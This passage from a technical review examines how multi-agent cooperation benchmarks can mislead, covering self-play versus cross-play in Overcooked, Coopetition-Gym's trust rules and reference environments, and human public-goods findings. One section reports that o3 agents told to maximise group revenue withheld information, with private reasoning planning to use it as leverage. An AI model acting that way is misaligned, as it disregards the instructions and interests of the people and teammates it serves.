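The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent, whether or not it could see. The earlier high scores had come from an agreement within the group that didn't help the agents work with other partners.

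A further experiment showed that the networks were capable of something better. New agents trained from the start with two partners that cycled through their actions, beginning each run at a random point in the cycle. A convention did not help, because the agents had to work out where in the cycle their partners were. Agents with memory learned this skill, which the original game had not required. Reactive agents did worse, and agents without observations failed.

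Established benchmarks can have the same weakness. On some MaBrax robots, agents that received neither observations nor a clock still earned a substantial return.

### New partners or unfamiliar situations

Testing agents with new partners can reveal that they rely on conventions learned with their training partners. Researchers call it self-play when agents are tested with the partners they trained with, and cross-play when those partners trained separately. Zero-shot coordination aims for good cross-play without any practice together. A much lower score in cross-play may mean that the agents' conventions are incompatible, but it may also mean that the new partner led them into situations they never met in training.

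*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees the bulb and must name the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob doesn't need an agreement with Alice. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice scored perfectly with every partner.

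Gessler and colleagues suspected the same of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Researchers often use it to study coordination with people. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents separately, let members of different pairs play together, and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. They then trained new agents that started their practice runs from these saved states, and updated the collection during training. The new agents still practised only in self-play, so they could not agree on conventions with the partners they would meet later.

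| Kitchen | Self-play, standard training | Cross-play, standard training | Self-play, wider range of states | Cross-play, wider range of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Two kitchens showed no loss. In Forced Coordination, the wider range of states removed almost all of the loss, which is strong evidence that the agents had been meeting unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

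The results for the other two kitchens support a more cautious version of this claim. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank by 58% in Counter Circuit and by 40% in Coordination Ring, where it was still 71 points. Part of the remaining gap exists because self-play scores also improved. Cross-play scores in Coordination Ring rose to 198, close to the 214 that the original agents scored with their own partners. But some of the remaining gap could reflect incompatible habits.

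The redesigned game, OvercookedV2, requires agents to share information. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe varies at random, and in some layouts only one cook can see the recipe. That cook might signal the recipe by placing an onion on a certain counter, but a partner that trained with someone else wouldn't understand the signal. In one type of layout, a cook can also press a button that reveals the recipe but incurs a small penalty. In self-play, agents have a reason to invent a private signal instead, because it avoids the penalty.

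To validate the redesign, Gessler and colleagues repeated the training on a wider range of states. In one layout where partners have to develop signals as they play, agents scored 161 in self-play and −55 in cross-play (wrong deliveries lose points), a gap about as large as under standard training. But in a layout where cooks must infer the recipe from the ingredients their partner uses, the wider range of states reduced the gap from 138 to 54, so that layout still tests familiarity with states to a large extent.

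A small gap can also mislead when agents are weak. In the same layout, agents trained as partners for a varied population had a gap of only 25 points, but they scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. The results need to include both scores.

The 2026 audit found that a teammate's information helped to predict actions in nine of the eleven OvercookedV2 scenarios, as the designers intended, compared with one of five in the original. But memory did not raise returns in any of the eleven. A high self-play score on OvercookedV2 is therefore poor evidence of memory, even though the game has hidden information.

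### Unhelpful or incapable?

Researchers can do part of a task for a commercial language model and see whether its score rises, since they usually cannot retrain the model without a particular ability. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) used this method in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, in a game where agents lose nothing by helping.

Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A sender keeps its own copy and earns revenue only from the tasks it submits itself, so helping neither raises nor lowers its revenue. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole group.

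Agents can do well by following a simple rule: request everything missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as possible. A program that followed this rule completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and reported each model's result as a percentage of that figure. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, a low score should mean the agents withheld information. When the program answered all the requests, a low score should mean the agents failed to ask for what they needed or to submit their work.

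| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

In the normal game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both appear to cooperate poorly, but for opposite reasons. The o3 agents did their own work almost perfectly once they received the information, but shared little of it. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but often failed to request information or submit finished tasks.

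Other evidence supports this reading of o3. The researchers classed 39% of its written private reasoning as explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. When they gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of the value of a task for each piece of information shared, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks.

The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. In the normal game, its agents answered 95% of the requests they received, and the group reached half of the maximum output. When the program made the requests, output fell to 17%. A consistent tendency to withhold would have lowered both scores. Something about the automated requests, perhaps their number, seems to have changed how the agents played.

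The models' responses to the remedies also don't fully match the diagnosis. Of the three models that seemed to withhold information, only o3 gained more from the bonus than from instructions that spelled out the simple rule. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with those instructions and increased it by 75% with the bonus. Some agents may have understood the goal without realizing that it required them to answer every request.

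Yadav and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's general capability and its performance in the game (correlation 0.16). But with eight models, they could have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

### Tasks that one agent can finish alone

A team's success is poor evidence of cooperation if one member could have done all the work. The other may stand idle or get in the way, and the score will not show it. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a kitchen benchmark for language models, avoids this by giving the two agents separate areas and different sets of actions, so they cannot finish a dish without some exchange between them.

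This design makes cooperation necessary, but people also work together on tasks they could do alone, to finish sooner. *Beyond Task Success* describes an extension of the benchmark with layouts that either agent can complete on its own. These layouts test whether a second agent makes the work more efficient. The researchers searched the record of each run for repeated actions, late or unanswered requests, and corrections by the program that checks the agents' moves. Across three families of language models, teams that completed most of their tasks often had many such faults. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role.

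A solo agent's completion time provides a baseline for interpreting these findings. Suppose one agent prepares a meal in 60 steps and a pair takes 57. The pair completes every task, but the second agent saves only 5% of the time. If the pair takes 70 steps, the second agent slows the work down, although the completion rate is still 100%.

### Baselines that a suite should publish

A few simple agents would let users find many of these shortcuts without repeating the research.

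| Baseline | How it plays | What a similar score by a trained agent suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks actions at random | It has learned little that affects the score |
| Constant-action | Repeats one action throughout | The score does not require any response to events |
| Reactive | Responds only to the current observation | The score does not require memory |
| Solo | Does the task while its partners stay idle | The partners contribute little |

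In Coopetition-Gym's team production game, four agents that always work at maximum effort earn 205 each per step by the formula discussed earlier, which is the social optimum. A constant-action agent paired with copies of itself can therefore get the best possible score without observing anything. Such a score can show that an algorithm found a cooperative level of effort, but not that its agents respond to one another. To test for that, a suite needs partners that change their behaviour during a run, and a constant-action agent that faces the same partners.

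How good a score looks depends on whether the scale starts at zero or at random play. In this game, four agents that choose their effort at random earn about 130 each, or 63% of the optimum. Selfish agents at the equilibrium earn 161 each, which is 79% of the optimum but only 41% of the way from random play to the optimum. If one agent works at full effort while the other three do nothing, the group still gets 41% of its best total payoff.

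For language models, a reactive baseline can be the same model with the history left out of the prompt. Simple hand-written rules are also useful baselines. In the game by Yadav and colleagues, one such rule completed 204 tasks, while the best of the eight models completed 161.

Designers should tune the trained baselines as carefully as the agents they want to evaluate, and try more than one algorithm. If Ellis and colleagues had used only MAPPO, they would have missed that scripted teams can score well on one of SMAC's maps.

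## Can one reference environment predict results across a group of environments?

Training agents on a whole suite is expensive and slow. Pant and Yu spent about $10,500 on cloud computing to evaluate Coopetition-Gym, and one algorithm needed about 92 hours for a single training run in ApacheProject-v0, a model of an open-source software community. Users could avoid most of this training if results in one environment in each tier predicted results in the other four.

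For three of their four tiers, Pant and Yu name an environment where failure suggests poor results in the tier's other environments. They call TrustDilemma-v0 the diagnostic reference for the trust tier because an algorithm that cannot solve it is unlikely to do well in any environment there. They give ReciprocalDilemma-v0 the same role in the reciprocity tier. In the collective-action tier, they expect algorithms that fail TeamProduction-v0 to miss the more elaborate forms of cooperation in the other environments. The interdependence tier has no reference environment.

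### How trust works in TrustDilemma-v0

In each of 100 rounds, two agents decide how much of their 100 units to invest, with the payoffs described earlier. Each agent also has a level of trust in the other, between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. Trust rises when the partner invests more than a baseline of 35 and falls when the partner invests less. Coopetition-Gym's documentation first turns the partner's investment into a signal:

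s = 1.5 × (investment − 35) / 35

Trust T then changes by

- 0.15 × s × (1 − T) if s is positive
- 0.45 × s × T if s is negative.

Suppose both agents invest 60 in every round. The signal is then 1.07, and each round closes 16% of the gap between current trust and 1. After ten rounds, trust has risen from 0.5 to 0.91. If one agent now invests 10, which is as far below the baseline as 60 is above it, its partner's trust drops to 0.47, lower than it was before the ten rounds.

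The two rates differ by a factor of three, as mentioned earlier, but the actual speeds also depend on the current level of trust, and a lapse lowers trust most when trust is high. For signals of equal size, trust falls 27 times as fast as it rises when it is at 0.9, three times as fast at 0.5, and equally fast at 0.25.

Trust (T) multiplies payoffs by 1 + κT. If κ is 1.5, the value the documentation lists for signal sensitivity, a rise in trust from 0.5 to 0.9 increases payoffs by 34%. A serious violation also adds 0.5 to a separate measure of reputation damage, and trust cannot exceed 1 minus this damage. The damage fades by 2% per round, so trust cannot reach 0.9 again until about 80 rounds after a single violation. If average trust falls below 0.05, the game ends early.

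These rules explain why Pant and Yu expect the environment to be informative. A defection affects many later rounds, so a successful agent must plan far ahead. The other environments in the tier use the same kind of trust model with added complications, so an algorithm that cannot manage trust in the simplest case should not be able to manage it in harder ones.

The argument is reasonable, but it does not establish that an algorithm fails because of a problem with trust. As shown earlier, a single round offers almost no temptation to defect, and the trust mechanism also favours investing. An algorithm that fails when nearly every incentive favours investing may have a more basic problem, such as too little exploration. That problem would probably hurt its performance in other environments too, so the claim about the tier could be true for reasons unrelated to trust.

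The published versions of the mechanism also differ. Pant and Yu's report uses rates of 0.10 and 0.30 and a signal that levels off quickly. With a baseline of 35, investing 37 builds trust almost as fast as investing 100, so trust depends on whether a partner invests more than the baseline, but hardly on how much more.

### A gate or a predictor?

Pant and Yu describe the reference environment as a gate, meaning that an agent that fails there will also fail in the others. Readers may easily mistake it for a predictor, meaning that an agent's rank there forecasts its rank in the others. Different results would count against each reading.

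| | Does well in the other environments | Does poorly in the other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the reference environment | Fits both readings | Fits the gate, counts against the predictor |
| Fails the reference environment | Counts against both | Fits both readings |

Since Pant and Yu say "unlikely", one exception would not refute the gate, but several would. A gate can save computing time by screening out weak algorithms, but it doesn't justify reporting a good TrustDilemma score as evidence of a good result across the tier.

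Under private reward, a competent selfish learner could look good in the reference environment, TeamProduction-v0, and contribute nothing in PublicGoods-v0, which belongs to the same tier. Purely selfish learners earn 79% of the best possible payoff in TeamProduction-v0, as calculated earlier, while Coopetition-Gym's documentation puts the selfish contribution in PublicGoods-v0 at zero. This mismatch would be a serious problem if TeamProduction-v0 were used as a predictor, but not if it were used as a gate.

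Both the gate and the table require a definition of "solve", and neither Pant and Yu's report nor the documentation for TrustDilemma provides one. The choice matters even for the few agents whose results the documentation lists:

| Possible definition | Agents that solve the game |
|---|---|
| Final trust of at least 0.70 | MAPPO, IPPO |
| Average investment of at least 70% | A constant policy that invests 75% |
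| Higher return than tit-for-tat | MAPPO, IPPO and the constant policy |

(Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move.) Someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could make the same algorithm pass or fail. The definition should also cover mixed results across training runs, because Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* prescribes five runs per algorithm, and an algorithm might reach the threshold in only three.

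### What the other trust environments require

The five trust environments differ in more than difficulty.

| Environment | Rounds | What an agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| TrustDilemma-v0 | 100 | Two equal partners who start with moderate trust |
| RecoveryRace-v0 | 150 | Two partners who start with low trust and damaged reputations |
| CooperativeNegotiation-v0 | 100 | Binding agreements and penalties for breaking them |
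| ReputationMarket-v0 | 100 | A market where public reputation changes each agent's reward |
| SLCD-v0 | 40 | The Samsung-Sony joint venture, with unequal dependence |

Negotiation is likely to produce exceptions to the gate. In Coopetition-Gym's *CooperativeNegotiation-v0*, two agents form an agreement when their proposed investments are within 10 units of each other, and the agreed level is the average of the two. An agent that later departs from this level by more than 10 units receives a penalty of three times the difference. If the agents have agreed on 80, dropping to 35 brings an immediate penalty of 135 units, so even an agent that ignores the future has a strong reason to keep the agreement. An algorithm that fails TrustDilemma because it is short-sighted might therefore do well here.

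The penalty also applies to agents that invest more than they agreed. If two agents have settled on 20 and one raises its investment to 60, that agent pays 120. In TrustDilemma, the same move would build trust. An algorithm that has learned to raise its investment whenever it can would do well in the reference environment but could do badly in this one.

In Coopetition-Gym's *RecoveryRace-v0*, agents start with trust of 0.25 and reputation damage of 0.5, and succeed when trust reaches 0.9, which requires damage of 0.1 or less. The documentation estimates that the damage will take about 40 rounds to fade, which would be right if it fell by 0.01 each round. But the printed rule reduces it by 1% of its current value, which takes about 160 rounds. The game ends after 150 rounds, when the ceiling on trust is still 0.889, so no algorithm can reach the target. If the code follows the printed rule,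 algorithms that fail TrustDilemma will also fail here, but only because every algorithm does, so the gate holding would not be evidence that TrustDilemma predicts recovery.

If recovery is possible, ranking agents by return could also put those that fail at the stated task above those that succeed. Success ends the run, so an agent that recovers in round 80 gives up the rewards of the last 70 rounds. Unless the bonus for recovery makes up for this, an agent that keeps trust just below 0.9 gets a higher return.

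Coopetition-Gym's *ReputationMarket-v0* adds competition over public reputation, which places each agent in one of four tiers. The lowest tier multiplies an agent's reward by 0.40 and the highest by 1.30. Pant and Yu list this environment with two agents in one table and five in another. With five, an agent has to consider observers outside a transaction, which TrustDilemma never requires.

It is also not entirely clear which environments belong to the tier. Pant and Yu's list of environments puts the Samsung-Sony case under trust and the Renault-Nissan alliance under interdependence, but their table of case studies reverses the two. The documentation also rates PartnerHoldUp-v0, an interdependence environment, as more sensitive to trust than TrustDilemma itself. Anyone testing the claim has to decide which environments it covers before looking at the scores.

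The environments in the reciprocity tier also vary. ReciprocalDilemma-v0 has two agents, 100 rounds and, according to the documentation, almost the same equilibrium and optimum as TrustDilemma. The rest of its tier includes a four-agent game in which reputation passes between strangers and a six-agent commons with escalating sanctions. ReciprocalDilemma may therefore predict results in TrustDilemma better than in the rest of its own tier.

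### How to test the claim

A test needs a table with a row for each algorithm and a column for each environment. Researchers can fill it by training every algorithm under the same reward setting and averaging payoffs over several training runs. They can then test both readings:

1. Apply the agreed threshold and count how many algorithms fail TrustDilemma but do well elsewhere in the tier.
2. Rank the algorithms in TrustDilemma and in each of the other four environments, and calculate the four rank correlations.
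3. Predict results that played no part in fitting the relationship, by leaving out one environment or one algorithm at a time.
4. Repeat everything with each of the other environments as the reference.

Rank correlations avoid comparing payoffs on different scales. If the test needs an average across games, researchers can first rescale each game's payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* does this by setting universal defection to 0 and the cooperative outcome to 1.

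The count for the gate can be interpreted only alongside the number of algorithms that do well in the rest of the tier. Suppose 16 algorithms take part, four fail TrustDilemma, and none of these four does well in the rest of the tier. If eight of the 16 do well there, four algorithms chosen at random would all be unsuccessful only 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence for the gate. If only three of the 16 do well, the same result would occur by chance 39% of the time, so almost any environment can look like a gate when the tier is very hard.

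Leaving out algorithms one at a time can make the predictor look more accurate than it is when some are variants of each other. MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG share much of their design, so a predictor fitted to two of them may work well on the third even if it fails on algorithms with a different design. Leaving out the whole family together is safer.

The comparison with other reference environments matters because good algorithms tend to do well in many environments. If PublicGoods-v0 predicts results in the trust tier as well as TrustDilemma does, the correlation probably reflects general learning ability. A more direct check would hold trust at 0.5 in TrustDilemma, whatever the agents do. If ranks in this version predict the tier's results equally well, TrustDilemma's predictive value does not come from changes in trust.

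### How much 16 algorithms can establish

Suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.6 between scores in TrustDilemma and scores in another trust environment. With 16 algorithms, the uncertainty is large. The usual calculation starts by transforming the correlation r:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.6, z is 0.693. Its standard error is 1/√(16 − 3), or 0.277, so a 95% interval for z runs from 0.149 to 1.237, which corresponds to correlations of 0.15 to 0.84. The interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider. The reference environment might therefore be almost useless or very good. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.5 would take about 190 algorithms.

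The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats the algorithms as independent. In Pant and Yu's trust results, LOLA and independent REINFORCE, both independent learners, have the same average (41,160) and the same standard deviation (22,002). They may have learned the same behaviour, or one entry may be an error, but either way the second adds no information. If the 16 algorithms provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89 and no longer excludes zero.

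More training runs per algorithm reduce the noise in the scores, which pulls the observed correlation towards zero. If each environment's scores have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.75 will appear as about 0.6. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting each algorithm's training runs in half and correlating the scores from the two halves. A correlation of 0.6 with another environment is impressive if TrustDilemma's own halves correlate at 0.65, but much less so if they correlate at 0.95.

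The four other environments in the tier provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because the same 16 algorithms supply the scores in all of them. They are also a small sample of possible trust games. TrustDilemma would have a one in five chance of being the best reference in its tier by luck alone. Testing the three claims together would be stronger, because the chance of all three named environments being the best in their tiers by luck is 1 in 125, assuming the tiers are independent.

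### What the published results contain

Pant and Yu don't test this in their report. They give no correlation between a reference environment and the rest of its tier, and they rank algorithms by tier average. The appendix on full rankings provides a command for generating tables but no tables by environment. *Benchmark Results* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a page on the project's website, describes comprehensive results across all twenty environments as forthcoming.

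The released data may be enough to run the test. Pant and Yu describe a file of average returns for every algorithm in every environment. They say it has 310 rows, but 18 algorithms in 20 environments, minus the nine pairings they excluded, should give at least 351. Anyone using the file should first find out which combinations are missing.

The tier averages cannot replace these data, because a single environment can dominate an average. In the collective-action tier, the strongest algorithm is ISAC, an independent learner with an average return of about 1.27 million. ApacheProject contributes 87% of the total behind this average, and TeamProduction contributes 1.4%. The tier ranking is therefore largely a ranking on ApacheProject, and is little help in judging how the reference environment relates to the other three.

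Pant and Yu report one relevant comparison for individual environments, between the best independent learner and the best algorithm that pools information during training. The pooling algorithms led in all five interdependence environments, and the independent learners led in four of the five collective-action environments. The winner varied more between environments in the trust and reciprocity tiers, for which Pant and Yu make their broadest claims. This variation weakens the case for using one environment to predict the others in those two tiers, although the comparison covers only the best algorithm of each type and does not affect the gate.

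Results for MAPPO, which pools information during training, are harder to interpret.

| Agent | Return in TrustDilemma, from the documentation | Average return in the trust tier, from Pant and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 162.8 | 28,990 |
| IPPO | 145.2 | not listed |
| Tit-for-tat | 128.5 | 44,762 |
| Random | 82.4 | 32,418 |

MAPPO is the best agent in the documentation's table, with almost twice the return of random play, but across the whole tier it scores 11% below random play. If both results are right, MAPPO solves the reference environment and fails in its tier. That is evidence against using the reference environment to predict results across the tier, though it is consistent with using it as a gate.

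But the two columns are not comparable. The documentation says its figures are the two agents' combined returns over an episode, but it also says that two agents who each invest 35 earn 144.6 together in a single round, so a hundred rounds should yield thousands. The training lengths and trust rates also differ, and the tier average gives most weight to the environments with the largest payoffs.

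Another result in Pant and Yu's report suggests that MAPPO did badly in TrustDilemma too. They compared each algorithm's return under integrated reward with its return under private reward. The partner's payoff in TrustDilemma is never negative, so the same behaviour should earn at least as much under integrated reward. Yet MAPPO's return there fell more than in any other combination of algorithm and environment. It must have learned worse behaviour under integrated reward, perhaps letting trust collapse and ending the game early. On this evidence MAPPO fails both the reference environment and the tier, which would support both readings. The scores by environment could settle the matter.

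The tier averages provide a useful baseline for judging any future correlation. Fourteen of the training algorithms have comparable averages in the interdependence, trust and reciprocity tiers. Their ranks in the trust tier correlate at 0.86 with their ranks in the interdependence tier and at 0.84 with those in the reciprocity tier. Because results from the other two tiers already predict trust-tier ranks quite well, a correlation of 0.8 for TrustDilemma would be weak evidence that it measures something specific to trust.

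This baseline is also ambiguous. Some interdependence environments also involve trust, and all the reciprocity environments do, so the high correlations could come from trust mechanisms that the tiers share. They could also come from general learning ability or from a few environments with large payoffs. The version of TrustDilemma with constant trust would help distinguish shared trust mechanisms from general learning ability.

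MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG broke down numerically in all 13 of their runs in ApacheProject under integrated reward. Pant and Yu report no such failures in TeamProduction, so the reference environment did not reveal this problem. M3DDPG also broke down in seven runs of ReciprocalDilemma. Pant and Yu leave broken runs out of their rankings, which is defensible when comparing returns. But a test of the gate should count these runs as failures, because excluding them would remove the algorithms that most clearly failed the reference environment.

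### Choosing a reference from the data

Pant and Yu chose their reference environments by reasoning about what the games require. Researchers in other fields have instead searched existing scores for a small set of tasks whose scores predict those on the rest.

In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) used algorithms' published scores on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games to find the five games whose scores best predicted the median over all 57. Estimates from these five games (Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert) were typically within about 10% of the true median. A set of ten games captured 80% of the variance in the logarithms of scores across the benchmark.

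This predictor estimates an overall score, so an algorithm can have an accurately predicted median and still do unexpectedly badly in a particular game. There are also about 4.2 million ways to choose five games from 57, and some will fit past scores well by luck, so the chosen set must be tested on other algorithms. A Coopetition-Gym tier has only five candidates for a single reference environment, which limits this risk but may leave no good candidate.

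For language models, several methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, the probability is 73%. Once researchers have estimated a and b from many models' answers, they can estimate a new model's ability from a few well-chosen questions.

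*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions to estimate scores on MMLU, an exam-style test with about 14,000 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined size. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chose each new question according to the model's estimated ability, as some computerised exams do for people.

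These methods could choose from thousands of questions, and *metabench* also used data from thousands of models. Coopetition-Gym has 20 environments and 16 training algorithms, so the methods' success in shortening language-model tests is little reason to expect that one cooperation game can represent five. Their success also doesn't show that a short test measures a particular ability. *metabench* found that a single common factor accounted for most of the differences in total score, and Kearns's work, discussed earlier, suggests that such factors may largely reflect model size.

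*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested eleven of these methods on 19 benchmarks. A simple alternative, fitting a regression to a random sample of questions, did better than most of them. This is a good reason to compare TrustDilemma with randomly chosen environments. The methods worked best for models similar to those already in the data. When new models were more accurate than all earlier ones, no existing method consistently beat the plain average over a random sample.

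The same limit would apply to a reference environment. If TrustDilemma predicted the trust tier for these 16 reinforcement-learning algorithms, researchers would still have to check that it does so for language-model agents, which fail for different reasons. For example, agents based on one language model may all invest generously because the prompt mentions trust, while a reinforcement learner has no prompt.

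If a team uses TrustDilemma to screen algorithms and stops training every one that fails, it will never discover those that would have done well in the other environments. Running a random share of the failures through the whole tier would reveal some of them, and would take a fraction of the compute needed to evaluate every algorithm in every environment.

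## Which findings from human experiments can serve as a test?

The documentation for PublicGoods-v0, Coopetition-Gym's version of the public goods game, lists four findings from human experiments: people contribute about 50% of what they have, contributions decay over time, punishment helps, and communication helps. Designers can compare their agents with people on a finding like these if it is stable and the game lets agents do what the people did. PublicGoods-v0 can test only the first two because an agent's only action is to contribute, so it can't send a message or fine a free-rider.

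Stability is harder to judge. In the survey *Public Goods*, Ledyard (1997) warns that many factors interact in unknown ways and that "nothing is known for sure", but still lists the return on contributions, the number of players and communication as having strong effects. Later experiments have added to this list and shown where some of the effects reverse.

### Contributions start near half and then fall

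*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) summarises 12 experiments without punishment. In the first rounds, people contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing, and many of the others contributed very little.

The starting level of contributions depends on the game's design. Coopetition-Gym cites Isaac and Walker (1988), *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, for the 50% figure, but their main result concerns the number of players and the return. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, found average contributions of 73% across a wide range of games without punishment. Many of their games let players chat, or started with everyone's money in the pool and let players withdraw it.

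In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline in contributions to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people want to contribute if others do, but a little less than the others. If everyone starts at 10 tokens and then gives 80% of the previous round's average, contributions fall to 1.3 tokens by the tenth round, although nobody has learned anything about the payoffs. Fischbacher and Gächter also point out that contributions recovered when James Andreoni restarted the game in a 1988 experiment. If contributions had declined because people learned that free-riding pays, those people would have had no reason to start contributing again.

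People also differ in how they respond to others. In a 2001 experiment, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

A reinforcement learner reproduces the decline in human contributions only if its own contributions fall within a single run of the game. If they fall over thousands of training runs instead, the agent is learning to free-ride, and restarting the game will not raise them again.

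### Changing the return or the number of players

In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, Zelmer (2003) found that people contributed more when the marginal per-capita return was higher, when they could communicate, when groups stayed together, and when the instructions framed contributing positively. They contributed less when they had unequal endowments, had taken part in such experiments before, or first had to state what they expected others to do.

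Goeree et al. (2002) call the effect of the return the most consistent in these games, but note that raising the return changes two things at once. In a group of four, raising it from 0.4 to 0.75 cuts the cost of contributing a token from 0.6 to 0.25 and increases the others' combined gain from 1.2 to 2.25. An agent that cares only about its own cost and one that cares only about the others' gain would both have more reason to contribute. Researchers can separate the two motives by setting a contributor's own return on a token separately from the return to everyone else.

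The effect of group size depends on whether the return changes too. In PublicGoods-v0, for example, doubling the number of agents at a fixed multiplier lowers the return from 0.4 to 0.2. Isaac and Walker found that larger groups cooperate less efficiently when the return falls in this way. But when Isaac, Walker and Williams later kept the return at 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10, according to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. At a return of 0.75, size made no significant difference. An environment can therefore be tested by adding agents at a fixed multiplier and again by adding agents while raising the multiplier to keep the return constant, with different results expected in each test.

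### Punishment in one laboratory

Fehr and Gächter's experiment, published in 2000, is the usual reference for costly punishment. They had 112 students play a four-player public goods game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. In some sessions the groups stayed the same, and in others they changed at random every round.

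In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Every point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9, and ten points cost 30. Players who cared only about money would never punish, so the standard prediction was that nobody would contribute, with or without punishment.

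| Groups | Punishment | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same members throughout | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New members every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New members every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

All ten groups that stayed together contributed more when punishment was allowed. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had had a chance to punish, so people evidently anticipated the threat. A reinforcement learner that has never encountered punishment cannot anticipate it, so the jump is a fair test only for agents with experience of several versions of the game.

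Players differed widely in ways the averages don't show. In the last round without punishment, 53% of players in stable groups and 75% of those in changing groups contributed nothing. With punishment, 82.5% of players in stable groups contributed everything. In changing groups, contributions were spread over the whole range, and the most common amount, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14% of choices.

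### The same game in 16 cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by three tokens. The table shows the average contributions in six of the cities.

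| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions. Participants in these and other cities also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and suggest that a likely motive is revenge by low contributors against the people most likely to have punished them. Average contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

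A city's average contribution in the game without punishment is a weak predictor of how its participants will respond to punishment. Across all 16 cities, the ranks with and without punishment correlate at only 0.31. Melbourne had the lowest contributions without punishment and the largest increase with it.

A designer who claims that agents respond to punishment as people do should therefore specify which people. Alternatively, the designer can test the relationship that held across the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, by checking whether punishment fails to raise contributions in groups where agents often punish contributors. Herrmann and colleagues have published their data, so researchers can compare individual choices as well as averages.

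### When punishment makes groups better off

Alsobay and colleagues studied the effect of the rules by varying 14 features of the game at once. They sampled 360 combinations and recruited 7,100 people online. They paired each game with punishment with an otherwise identical game without it. Groups had 2 to 20 players, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and the return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7.

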